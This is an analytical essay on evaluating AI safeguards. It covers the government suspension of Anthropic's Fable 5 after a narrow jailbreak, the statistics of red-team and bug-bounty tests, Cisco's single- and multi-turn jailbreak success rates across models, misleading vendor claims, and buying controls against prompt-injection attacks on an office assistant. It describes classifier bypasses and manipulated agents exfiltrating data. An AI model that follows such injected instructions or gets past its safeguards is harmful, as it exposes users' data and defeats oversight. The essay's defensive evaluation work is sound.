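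Two weeks later, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again (full text: Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the wrong people would obtain the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

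It came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and passes whatever it blocks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

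The 99 per cent figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a reworked version. By the earlier formula, repeating the original technique 460 times would very probably get an attacker past the classifier. But Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and if that is right, the number of attempts hardly matters.

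### The case for withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation and couldn't then dismiss a jailbreak of it. Newswav's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* quotes him as saying that neither the government nor the "trusted partner" who found the jailbreak shared Anthropic's view that it wasn't serious. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's "reasonable safety request."

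The shutdown can also be defended as a precaution, because officials had to act before anyone knew how much the jailbreak could extract. Let *q* be the chance that it gave access to Mythos-level abilities, *H* the expected daily harm if it did, and *S* the daily harm from a shutdown. Suspending the model while experts investigate makes sense if *qH* > *S*, which can hold even when *q* is small. A shutdown can also be reversed, while the damage from a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid may be permanent. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of already using the jailbreak, and *H* would be higher if they were right. But the basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic disputes it.

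### The case against

Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the jailbreak would add almost no risk, because an attacker could have used another product.

These tests show that models less capable than Fable 5 could have produced the examples in Amazon's report, but not how much the technique could have extracted at most. A better test would have applied the technique to problems that only Mythos 5 can solve. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe a test of this kind.

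The design of Fable 5's classifiers makes Anthropic's claim more plausible. The company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that fools a classifier slightly still won't obtain anything dangerous. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and says Amazon's technique got past the classifiers only for requests within it. If so, the researchers did bypass the control, because they obtained something it was meant to block, but they gained no dangerous ability. A wide margin makes bypasses more common but less serious on average. A rule that counts all bypasses equally would discourage developers from using such a margin.

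Anthropic also argued that if regulators withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, they would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Test results support this. AISI found even universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its 2025 report, and Fable 5 had a narrow jailbreak although, according to Anthropic, no tester had found a universal one. Such a rule would also treat Fable 5 the same as a model that costs $58 to break, leaving developers with little reason to build stronger safeguards. And it would discourage companies from looking for weaknesses, since a report of one could get their product withdrawn.

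A shutdown also takes the model away from defenders. In an open letter quoted by SC Media, more than 100 security leaders and experts, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asked the government to lift the controls. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also said that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, and that defenders should assume their adversaries already have models almost as powerful. If adversaries do have such models, the shutdown mostly weakened people who obey the rules.

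Other critics objected to the procedure. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the government effectively withdrew a technology worldwide by secret letter and without warning. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)). Just Security argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI, the department may have no alternative to private, one-off directives. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. These objections don't show that the order was wrong on the merits, but a published standard would have let Anthropic know in advance what sort of jailbreak would lose it the right to sell the model.

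### When a jailbreak should be enough

A single jailbreak is a poor reason to withdraw a model, because every model can be jailbroken. It can be a good reason to suspend the model for a few days if investigators have grounds to think the jailbreak gives people abilities they can't get elsewhere. The grounds for suspending Fable 5 weakened once Anthropic showed that weaker models could do the same things, and a shutdown of two and a half weeks looks too long on the public evidence. That judgement is tentative because most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, and the government may have had evidence it didn't publish.

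For a longer withdrawal, the approach of Clymer and colleagues suggests a stricter condition. The model's expected harm with the jailbreak in circulation must exceed a threshold set in advance, and the developer must be unable to repair the safeguards before the harm occurs. A published universal jailbreak for Mythos-level hacking would probably meet this condition within hours, while a narrow jailbreak that only helps with code review wouldn't meet it.

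Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The proposal doesn't yet include a way to combine the four scores. Adding them up would be a mistake, because a jailbreak that anyone can find and use would get two high scores even if it unlocked nothing that a free model doesn't already provide.

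A scale also wouldn't have settled the argument in June, which was mainly about the first score. Anthropic thought Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, and the government thought it gave them a weapon. An independent laboratory with access to both versions of the model could have tested who was right.

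## Testing a control and reading the result

An independent laboratory could have proved Amazon's jailbreak dangerous by using it to get Mythos-level hacking help from Fable 5, but failing to get that help wouldn't have proved it harmless. If the laboratory's staff had tried for a week and got nothing useful, someone else might still have succeeded in the second week.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a single successful attack can refute any claim that a system is secure, but no observation can confirm one. Such a claim covers the future, and an unbroken system may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

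### Claims that a test can refute

A single bypass would refute a vendor's claim that a product is impossible to bypass, but no number of years without one would refute a sceptic's prediction that somebody will bypass it eventually. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used a password of six lower-case characters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute a prediction that a thief will one day guess the password, but it would have refuted a prediction that a thief would guess it within a year.

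Nobody can refute the claim that a control is necessary, because nobody can observe that a system without it is secure. New attacks can therefore give a company reason to add a control, but no evidence can give it reason to remove one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Following it for 100 accounts, with random passwords of modest strength, would require memorizing the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

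Even the weaker claim that a control improves security is hard to refute, because the control may still help even if companies with it suffer as many attacks as companies without it. It may be a backup that makes a difference only when other controls fail. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack it is meant to stop may be so rare that a difference would show up only among millions of users over several years.

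Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the control should make an observable difference. For an AI control, testers can run the same attacks with and without it. If the control is a backup, they can switch off the layer in front of it first. If the attacks succeed just as often either way, the claim that the control improves security has failed under those conditions. The conditions must be specific. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a defender of the claim can always say that the testers weren't motivated enough.

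UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers they have in mind and any assumptions. One of its examples is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Taken literally, this requirement would be refuted by a single attack by anyone, and probably no developer could meet it. A requirement that a novice with $1,000 and 40 hours can't get working attack code is just as easy to refute, but a good control might meet it.

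The claim that a control has no bypass gains support when it survives a test that would probably have found one. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a skilled attacker could bypass a new detector, and a team of testers then finds no way past it. If the team had a 90 per cent chance of finding an existing bypass, the probability that one exists falls to 47 per cent. If the team had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the probability falls only to 89 per cent.

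So a buyer needs to know how good the testers are. The buyer can give them a second version of the control with a known weakness, without telling them what the weakness is, and see whether they find it. This only measures their ability to find weaknesses like the planted one, but if they miss an easy one, their failure to find any in the real control is not evidence that it is secure.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

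Suppose testers draw 300 attacks at random from a large collection, and the control stops all of them. The calculation used for FAR.AI's failed search then gives 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of the collection gets past the control. If 1 per cent did, the chance of the control stopping all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. When the control stops all of *n* attacks, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

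A control that lets through up to 1 per cent of attempts is not enough to protect a customer database from thieves who can make 1,000 attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that the thieves have less than a 10 per cent chance of getting through even once, the company would need to run about 28,000 test attempts without a single bypass.

If one of the 300 attacks succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate only rises from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent, but the testers now have a working bypass. An attacker who finds the same bypass may be able to use it every time.

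The calculation also assumes that the 300 attempts are independent. If they are 30 techniques, each worded in ten ways, and the wording makes no difference, the testers have made only 30 independent attempts and the limit is 9.5 per cent.

NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain, because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. Two models can differ significantly on the test questions without enough evidence to show that they differ on similar ones. If one vendor reports that its filter stopped 98 per cent of attacks and a rival reports 96 per cent, a buyer may therefore learn very little about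 which filter is better.

Neither measure covers attacks unlike those in the test. Suppose all 300 attacks on the office assistant's classifier were instructions in the body of an email, and the classifier doesn't read attachments. It would miss every malicious attachment even if it caught all 300 test attacks. The 1 per cent limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from the testers' collection. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks the collection left out, so the limit doesn't apply to his chance of success.

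Repeating each attack several times shows how consistently it works, which a single average doesn't. NIST found two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83 per cent, but answers to the same question were more consistent in one set than in the other. Repeating attacks can likewise show whether a 10 per cent success rate comes from attacks that each work occasionally or from a few that work every time. Limiting the number of attempts helps against attacks that work occasionally, but the developer has to repair the weakness behind those that work every time.

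### What a test report has to state

A success rate means little unless the report also describes how the test was run. The table lists nine items that every report should include, with invented entries for a test in which outsiders try to get the office assistant to leak documents by email.

| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | A stranger who wants confidential files and can only send email | The result doesn't cover an employee who can use the assistant directly |
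| Knowledge of the control | Testers had a description of the classifier but no copy of it | An attacker with a copy could practise in private |
| Feedback | Testers saw whether the classifier quarantined each email | A real stranger would get no reply and would find it harder to improve his attack |
| Time and money | Two testers, 40 hours each, $5,000 of computing | A clean result after one hour would mean much less |
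| Attempts per goal | Up to 200 emails for each of 20 documents | A 1 per cent chance per email becomes 87 per cent over 200 independent emails |
| Scoring | An attack succeeds if the document leaves the company | Counting every email that passes the classifier would give a higher rate |
| False refusals | The classifier quarantined 12 of 10,000 ordinary emails | A classifier that quarantines everything would stop every attack |
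| Version | Classifier 3.2, with its threshold, the model and all settings on the test date | A later change could undo the result |
| Who paid | The vendor, which could decide whether to publish | Readers may see only the favourable tests |

Standard categories would make threat models easier to compare. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft for NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. If two reports use the same categories, a buyer can check whether they describe the same attacker before comparing their rates.

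Scoring often requires judgement. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. A report that counts only successes and failures must set a threshold on that scale, and moving the threshold can change the success rate a good deal even if the control stays the same. It is harder to judge whether an answer would really help somebody do harm. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence, NIST asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring such help.

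A vendor that pays for tests may be able to choose which results to publish, even if the testers are honest. Suppose the vendor hires five teams, and each has an even chance of finding a bypass. The chance that at least one team finds nothing is 97 per cent, and the vendor can publish that team's report. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of all the tests the vendor commissioned. It would be better still if the vendor agreed before each test to publish the results, whatever they are.

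### What Cisco's comparison measured

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by Cisco, which sells AI security products, shows how much these details matter. The study tested 15 models that customers can use only through the developer's service. In the single-turn test, each model responded once to each of 2,006 prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adjust the attack over several exchanges in response to the model's answers. The table shows the attack success rates for seven configurations.

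| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

The single-turn results don't predict the multi-turn ones. A buyer who relied on the single-turn test would consider Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 about equally safe, but in the multi-turn test, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Nova 2 Lite looked poor in the single-turn test but had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models.

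The comparison doesn't establish the claim in the study's subtitle that these models "collapse under iterative pressure". An attacker who is allowed several turns can begin with the best single-turn prompt, so extra turns can't make the strongest possible attack weaker. Yet attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded much less often in the multi-turn test, probably because the two tests used different attacks and asked for different things. The gap between the two columns therefore combines the effect of extra turns with the effect of changing the test. Conley and Chang describe their approach as comparative, not causal. To isolate the effect of extra turns, they would need to pursue the same goals in both tests and give the multi-turn attacker the single-turn prompts to start from.

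The comparison between the two Grok configurations is cleaner. On the same test, turning on reasoning, a setting that makes the model work through a request before it answers, cut the multi-turn success rate from 88 to 43 per cent. If a report names only "Grok 4.1 Fast", readers can't tell which rate applies. Conley and Chang reasonably ask developers to publish how such settings affect safety.

The number of attempts also affects how to read the multi-turn column, which gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of conversations that led to a harmful answer could therefore range from about 11 per cent, if the successes all fell in the same few conversations, to above 50 per cent, if no conversation had more than one. The study doesn't report which figure is closer.

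Small samples limit some of the other comparisons. Six models have multi-turn rates between 11 and 14 per cent, and chance could easily account for their order. The results for each model on each harmful subject mostly come from five attacks. By the clean-test formula, no successes in five attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to 45 per cent. Conley and Chang warn against relying on these figures.

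The study also gives no false refusal rates, so it can't show whether Nova 2 Lite resists attacks or just refuses a lot. It covers models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add. The results are useful for choosing which models to test further, but a company can't use them to estimate the risk of its own chatbot.

### What different kinds of test can show

Attacking over many conversation turns is one way to make a test more realistic. Testers also choose whether to use fixed prompts, automated attacks, or human attackers, and whether to test the complete system.

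| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompt set | Whether a new version does better or worse on known attacks, and how often it refuses harmless requests | How the control performs against someone who adapts |
| Automated search | What one method finds with a given budget | Whether another method would do better |
| Expert red team | How long skilled people need, including with new kinds of attack | A precise success rate, since few people take part |
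| Bug bounty | That a bypass exists, with a wide range of people looking for one | How hard people tried, if nobody reports anything |
| Test of the whole deployed system | Whether the layers, settings and staff work together | How often rare failures occur, since each attempt is slow and expensive |

Fixed test sets are popular because they are cheap and easy to repeat. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance for them in January 2026, covering how to choose a test, run it and report the results. NIST says such tests can't serve every purpose but considers them particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. International guidance from NAAIMES (2026) explicitly leaves out red-team tests of safeguards. A vendor who follows either document may have run a sound benchmark, but the record of broken defences shows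 that this isn't evidence that the control can withstand a determined attacker.

Developers can also train a model or filter on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the score then partly reflects memory. Some evaluators therefore keep their questions secret. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI kept secret 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It found that models often answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, so a test of only openly harmful requests would miss part of the problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a government programme that keeps its data from developers for the same reason, although its first tasks don't concern safeguards. Secrecy prevents memorisation, but the questions still don't adapt to the control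 being tested.

An automated search changes its attempts as it runs, and testers can repeat the same search with the same budget on every new version. A failed search is evidence of a limit only for that method, as with FAR.AI's price bounds. The results also depend on the program that scores each attempt. If that program wrongly counts harmless answers as successes, the search will use its budget to produce more of them.

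Experts can think of attacks that nobody has automated. Clymer and colleagues say a red team's results can support a safety case only if the team is more competent on average than the expected attackers, at least as well equipped, and well motivated. The safeguards in the test must also be no stronger than those in use, and the model must behave as it would with real users. The imaginary developer in their example records each tester's results separately, which prevents an average from hiding the best attacker. If one tester succeeds fully in two hours and nine fail completely in 40, the average success rate is 10 per cent, but the successful tester could publish the method.

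Bounties bring in more people to test a control, and they can continue after a product's release. But if no one claims the prize, the control may be strong, or the prize may be too small or poorly publicised. Someone who finds a bypass may also sell it elsewhere for more money. An unclaimed prize is more informative if the organiser records how many people took part and for how long, as Anthropic did when it tested its early classifiers. A developer also needs a way to receive and act on reports outside a bounty. AISI and the NCSC have explored how far software companies' methods for handling reported security flaws can be adapted to AI safeguards.

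Only a test of the complete system can show that the controls are connected correctly. Anthropic's test machines had an open internet connection that no test of the model would have revealed. A complete test can also include the people who receive alerts, if the organiser doesn't warn them. But a strong first layer may stop every attack, so the testers learn nothing about the layers behind it. Testers can avoid this by attacking the layers one at a time and combining the results, as in the STACK experiment.

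These tests therefore complement one another, and NIST now encourages organisations to combine them. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's draft "TEVV-Athlon" (short for test, evaluation, verification and validation) has an organisation build its own assessment from several events, like a decathlon, instead of using one standard test. A company can then match the tests to its own threat model, but results from different companies may be harder to compare.

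### How long a result stays valid

A bypass found in testing stays relevant until someone fixes the weakness, but a clean result starts to lose value immediately because the control, the system around it and attackers' tools all change. UK AISI recommends that developers reassess safeguards regularly, partly because new jailbreaks keep appearing, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also describes repeat evaluations as essential for tracking safeguards over time.

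None of this guidance gives a general expiry date for test results, and a single date would make little sense. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, so the exact version a red team attacks is replaced within a day. The safety case therefore relies on continued testing after release, not on a single result.

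Three months seems a reasonable maximum between serious tests of a detector that strangers can query. This is a judgement, based mainly on how quickly the cost of attacks fell in AISI's simulated network. A restriction can go longer without a new expert attack, but its assumptions need frequent checks. For example, a script can try a forbidden internet connection every day at almost no cost.

Some events should prompt a new test whatever the calendar says:

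- The vendor changes the model, the classifier, its threshold or a setting such as Grok's reasoning mode.
- The company gives the AI system a new tool, source of data or permitted recipient.
- Somebody publishes a bypass of the control, or of another control built on the same model.
- A new AI model makes the relevant attacks much cheaper.
- The operator discovers a successful attack, or the control suddenly blocks far more or far less than usual.

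Rerunning a small fixed set of attacks helps detect changes to a control, which vendors don't always announce. If a classifier that used to stop 290 of 300 known attacks now stops only 250, something has probably changed, and the company can ask the vendor what. The set should include every bypass found so far, along with reworded versions, so that the company notices if an update makes an old bypass work again. A new expert test is still needed when the score is stable, because the update may have allowed a bypass that the set doesn't cover.

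The threshold for a retest has to allow for chance. Conley and Chang suggest holding a release for review if the attack success rate for any of the three most successful techniques or the three weakest subject areas rises by more than 3 percentage points. They chose this figure to exceed the largest margin of error for a model's score on all 2,006 prompts. But one technique might account for only 100 of those prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points at a success rate of 30 per cent, so a 3-point rise could easily be chance. A company could use more prompts for each technique, or treat a small rise as a reason to repeat the test before delaying the release.

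When a test finds a bypass, the vendor has to revise either the control or its claim about the control. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. If testers get past the office assistant's classifier with an attachment, the vendor can make the classifier read attachments or limit its claim to the text of the email. Both responses are honest, but the narrower claim leaves the company exposed to the attack the testers demonstrated. The company needs another control for attachments, or a rule that keeps the assistant from opening them.

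## Choosing and buying controls

A company that needs another control for attachments will probably buy one, and it usually can't tell beforehand how well the competing products work. This gives a vendor who promises complete protection an advantage over one who admits to a failure rate.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained what can happen to a market when buyers can't judge quality. *Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, applies his explanation to security products and illustrates it with used cars. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, are worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't. A buyer with an even chance of getting either would pay $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only lemons are on sale, and once buyers notice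 this the price drops to $1,000.

*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) describes a USB memory stick called Secustick. Its maker claimed that the stick erased itself after several wrong passwords and that French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net found that it had no self-destruct feature, that its password protection was easy to bypass, and that it didn't encrypt the data. Schneier, a well-known security expert, admitted that he couldn't have told whether a rival's stick was better, because both makers made the same claims. A secure stick takes longer to design and test, so it costs more and reaches shops later. Buyers who can't see the difference choose the cheaper one, or compare something they can measure. Firewall reviews, for example, often reported speed instead of security.

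Any vendor can make a strong claim without testing its product, and such claims win sales when buyers take them at face value. Suppose one vendor reports that skilled testers took 40 hours to get past its detector, and another advertises that nothing gets past its own. A buyer who believes both will choose the second product, and the first vendor will lose a sale because it reported its test results honestly.

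Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that Akerlof's model doesn't fit security, because sellers may know as little as buyers. Anyone can kick a gate to see whether it holds. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but can't easily check that it would defeat a real burglar, who looks for gaps that a test may miss. If Grigg is right, the vendor of a useless control may sincerely believe in it, so a buyer can't find out whether it works just by asking.

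### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

In November 2001, Oracle began advertising its database products with the words "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." The next month, the British researcher David Litchfield revealed a common programming error in Oracle's application server that could let attackers gain remote access. He had also found at least seven other flaws that were still awaiting repair, according to The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002).

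By March 2002, CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2002-08 Multiple vulnerabilities in Oracle Servers* listed 19 weaknesses. Eight were insecure default settings, including well-known default passwords, and four were failures to enforce access controls. Attackers did not need much ingenuity to exploit many of these.

Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, replied that the slogan wasn't a literal claim but referred to the company's commitment to security and to fourteen independent security evaluations that its database server had passed. NCC Group's *Hackproofing Oracle Application Server* accepted the evaluations as a sign of that commitment but noted that the product had proved breakable. The evaluations covered the database server, though, and all except one of the entries in the CERT list concerned the application server, a separate product. The evaluations had also missed problems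 in the database server, where Litchfield found a serious flaw in every version going back to at least 1999.

Davidson also argued that the campaign improved security by forcing Oracle to live up to it. In 2003 she conceded that absolute security wasn't possible. According to iTnews' *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*, she said that after the launch, weekly port scans of Oracle's network (probes for a way in) rose from 2,000 to 30,000. Attacks were increasing across the internet in those years, so the slogan may not explain the whole rise. But a claim of absolute security invites attackers to disprove it, and the vendor's customers may also suffer if someone tries.

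### Claims that reached a regulator

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a deceptive advertising case against Evolv, whose AI-powered weapons scanners were in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. The school had to choose between few misses and few false alarms, although Evolv's advertising had promised both.

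A second charge concerned Evolv's advertised validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that Evolv helped this third party design the experiment and worked with it to remove negative findings from the test report. Evolv settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

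Workado claimed that its detector for AI-generated text was more than 98 per cent accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the model was built to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing material. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, it was right about 53 per cent of the time. The FTC ordered Workado to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025. A precise accuracy figure can mislead as badly as an absolute claim if it comes from the wrong kind of text.

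If the allegations are true, Evolv knew more than its customers, which fits Akerlof's model. Workado may fit Grigg's better, because the FTC's account doesn't show that the company had ever measured its product's accuracy on the text its customers submitted. A buyer therefore has to allow for vendors who hide bad results and vendors who never checked for them.

The FTC has brought other cases since. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen since 2024 over misleading claims about AI. Seven of the last eight concerned marketing to other businesses. In the latest, from May 2026, the FTC alleged that three marketing companies claimed to sell an AI tool that listened to conversations through smart devices, when they had no such tool and were reselling email lists. Fleischaker (2026), in *Operation AI Comply 2 Years Later*,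 reports that scrutiny of AI claims has intensified, including from the industry's own regulatory bodies.

But thirteen cases can cover only a tiny share of the products on sale, and they come after customers have paid. The Evolv settlement let some schools cancel their contracts but, as Ferguson points out, didn't require the company to return any money.

### Questions for a vendor

Buyers should find out exactly what an absolute claim means. The security company Xage, for example, calls a current product "jailbreak-proof". According to Xage's *Jailbreak-Proof AI Security*, the product relies on identity and access controls that clever wording can't manipulate. Xage (2026) describes a demonstration in which the product stops a hacked and manipulated AI agent from sending data out or damaging important systems. The attack on the agent still succeeds, so the real claim is that a compromised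 agent can't do certain kinds of harm. This is narrower than "jailbreak-proof", but it may well be true, and a buyer can test it.

Three questions should usually turn a slogan into a claim of this kind:

- What outcome does the product prevent?
- What has to be true about the customer's systems for it to work?
- Who has tried to get past it while knowing how it works, with how much time and money, and what did they find?

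For a control on attachments, a good answer to the first two questions might be "The assistant can't open any attachment except a plain text file, as long as all its mail passes through our gateway." The buyer can check this in an afternoon. The answer to the third question should be a complete test report, including the threat model and the number of false refusals.

A narrow claim is evidence in the product's favour because it is what economists call a signal, which Shostack describes as a message that is easy for a good provider to send and hard for a bad one. A vendor whose gateway works loses nothing by making the claim about text files, but a vendor whose gateway doesn't work risks being embarrassed by a test.

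Refusing to answer is evidence against the product. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all products work as claimed, and that 80 per cent of the vendors of working products answer all three questions, compared with 30 per cent of other vendors. If a vendor answers all three, the chance that its product works as claimed rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If it refuses any of them, the chance falls to 22 per cent. Some vendors have a legitimate reason to keep details from attackers, so the buyer should first offer to sign a confidentiality agreement; a refusal after that offer is stronger evidence against the product.

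Vendors can also back their claims with money, and Schneier mentions warranties as a common signal. Suppose a vendor charges $300,000 a year and promises to pay $500,000 if anyone disproves a written claim about the product. If the claim has a 5 per cent chance of failing within the year, the vendor's expected payout is $25,000. At 80 per cent, it is $400,000, which is more than the fee. Only a vendor confident in the product would offer this, but Grigg's objection applies here too, since some vendors are confident only because they have never tested the product. Grigg also found that security contracts often disclaim what the marketing promises, so the warranty has to be in the contract.

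An independent evaluation is weaker evidence when the vendor chooses the evaluator. Anderson contrasts two government schemes. Under the older American one, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, and so has an incentive to find the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputes over Common Criteria evaluations and found the approach unsatisfactory in all of them. A buyer should therefore choose the testers, even if the vendor pays. Several buyers can also share the cost, so that 20 companies would each pay $3,000 for a $60,000 test.

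### A purchase for the office assistant

Once a buyer has believable figures for two products, the next step is to work out what each would add. Suppose the company is choosing its first controls for the office assistant. Without any, it expects 100 successful attacks a year at an average cost of $50,000, or $5 million in total. It can buy a detector that lets 30 per cent of these attacks through, install a restriction on recipients that stops 80 per cent, or do both. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

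| Controls | Attacks that still succeed | Yearly saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | $0 |
| Detector only | 30 | $3.5 million |
| Restriction only | 20 | $4 million |
| Both, if their failures are independent | 6 | $4.7 million |

Together, the two controls save less than the $7.5 million sum of their separate savings, because both would stop many of the same attacks. The restriction leaves only 20 attacks, and the detector stops 14 of them, which saves another $0.7 million. Grigg gives a general formula for the benefit of a product that reduces both the probability of an attack and the cost of each one. The benefit is *L*(*s* + *S* − *sS*), where *L* is the expected loss, *s* the reduction in probability and *S* the reduction in cost. The same formula works for two independent controls that each stop a share of attacks. Here it gives $5 million × (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.56), or $4.7 million.

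Now suppose that the detector costs $300,000 a year and that staff spend another $125,000 worth of time releasing the harmless emails it quarantines. Its net benefit would be about $3.1 million on its own, but is only $275,000 after the restriction. To cover its total cost of $425,000, it has to stop at least 9 of the 20 remaining attacks.

Whether the detector can do that depends on which attacks remain. In every row of the next table, the detector used alone would stop 70 of the original 100 attacks.

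| Remaining attacks the detector stops | Added saving | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 20 | $0 | −$425,000 |
| 5 of 20 | $250,000 | −$175,000 |
| 14 of 20 (independent failures) | $700,000 | $275,000 |
| 20 of 20 | $1 million | $575,000 |

The restriction stops attackers from sending confidential files out of the company, so most of the remaining attacks might be fraudulent messages to colleagues. A detector trained to notice requests for confidential files could stop 65 of the 80 attacks that the restriction already blocks, but only 5 of the other 20. A different detector might stop only 40 of the original 100 attacks, but 16 of the 20 that remain. The second detector looks much worse in a product comparison, but at the same price the company should buy it because it adds $800,000 in value.

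The vendors' overall detection rates don't show this difference, so the company has to test each detector on attacks that get past the restriction. If a detector stops 14 of 20 such attacks, and those 20 are a fair sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. That whole range is above the 42.5 per cent the company needs to cover its costs, so even this small test gives some support for the purchase.

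The calculation so far also assumes that attackers don't react to the restriction. Suppose they find another way to succeed with half of the 80 attacks it blocks. Then 60 attacks still succeed, and the restriction saves only $2 million. The detector is now worth more because it has more attacks to stop. If it stopped a quarter of the 60, it would save $750,000, enough to cover its cost.

Using the average cost of an attack can also be misleading. If each theft of files costs $60,000 and each fraud costs $10,000, 80 thefts and 20 frauds still cost $5 million. But once the restriction has stopped the thefts, even a perfect detector could save only the $200,000 that the frauds cost.

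### An order of choice

For a system like the office assistant, the company should usually consider its options in this order:

1. Remove any access that the assistant doesn't need.
2. Restrict what it can do with the access that remains.
3. Add detectors for the attacks that are still possible.
4. Prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds.

Removing unneeded access comes first because it removes almost no useful function. If the assistant never needs to read the salary list, employees lose nothing when the company revokes the assistant's access to it. The stranger then can't get the list through the assistant, even if every other control fails.

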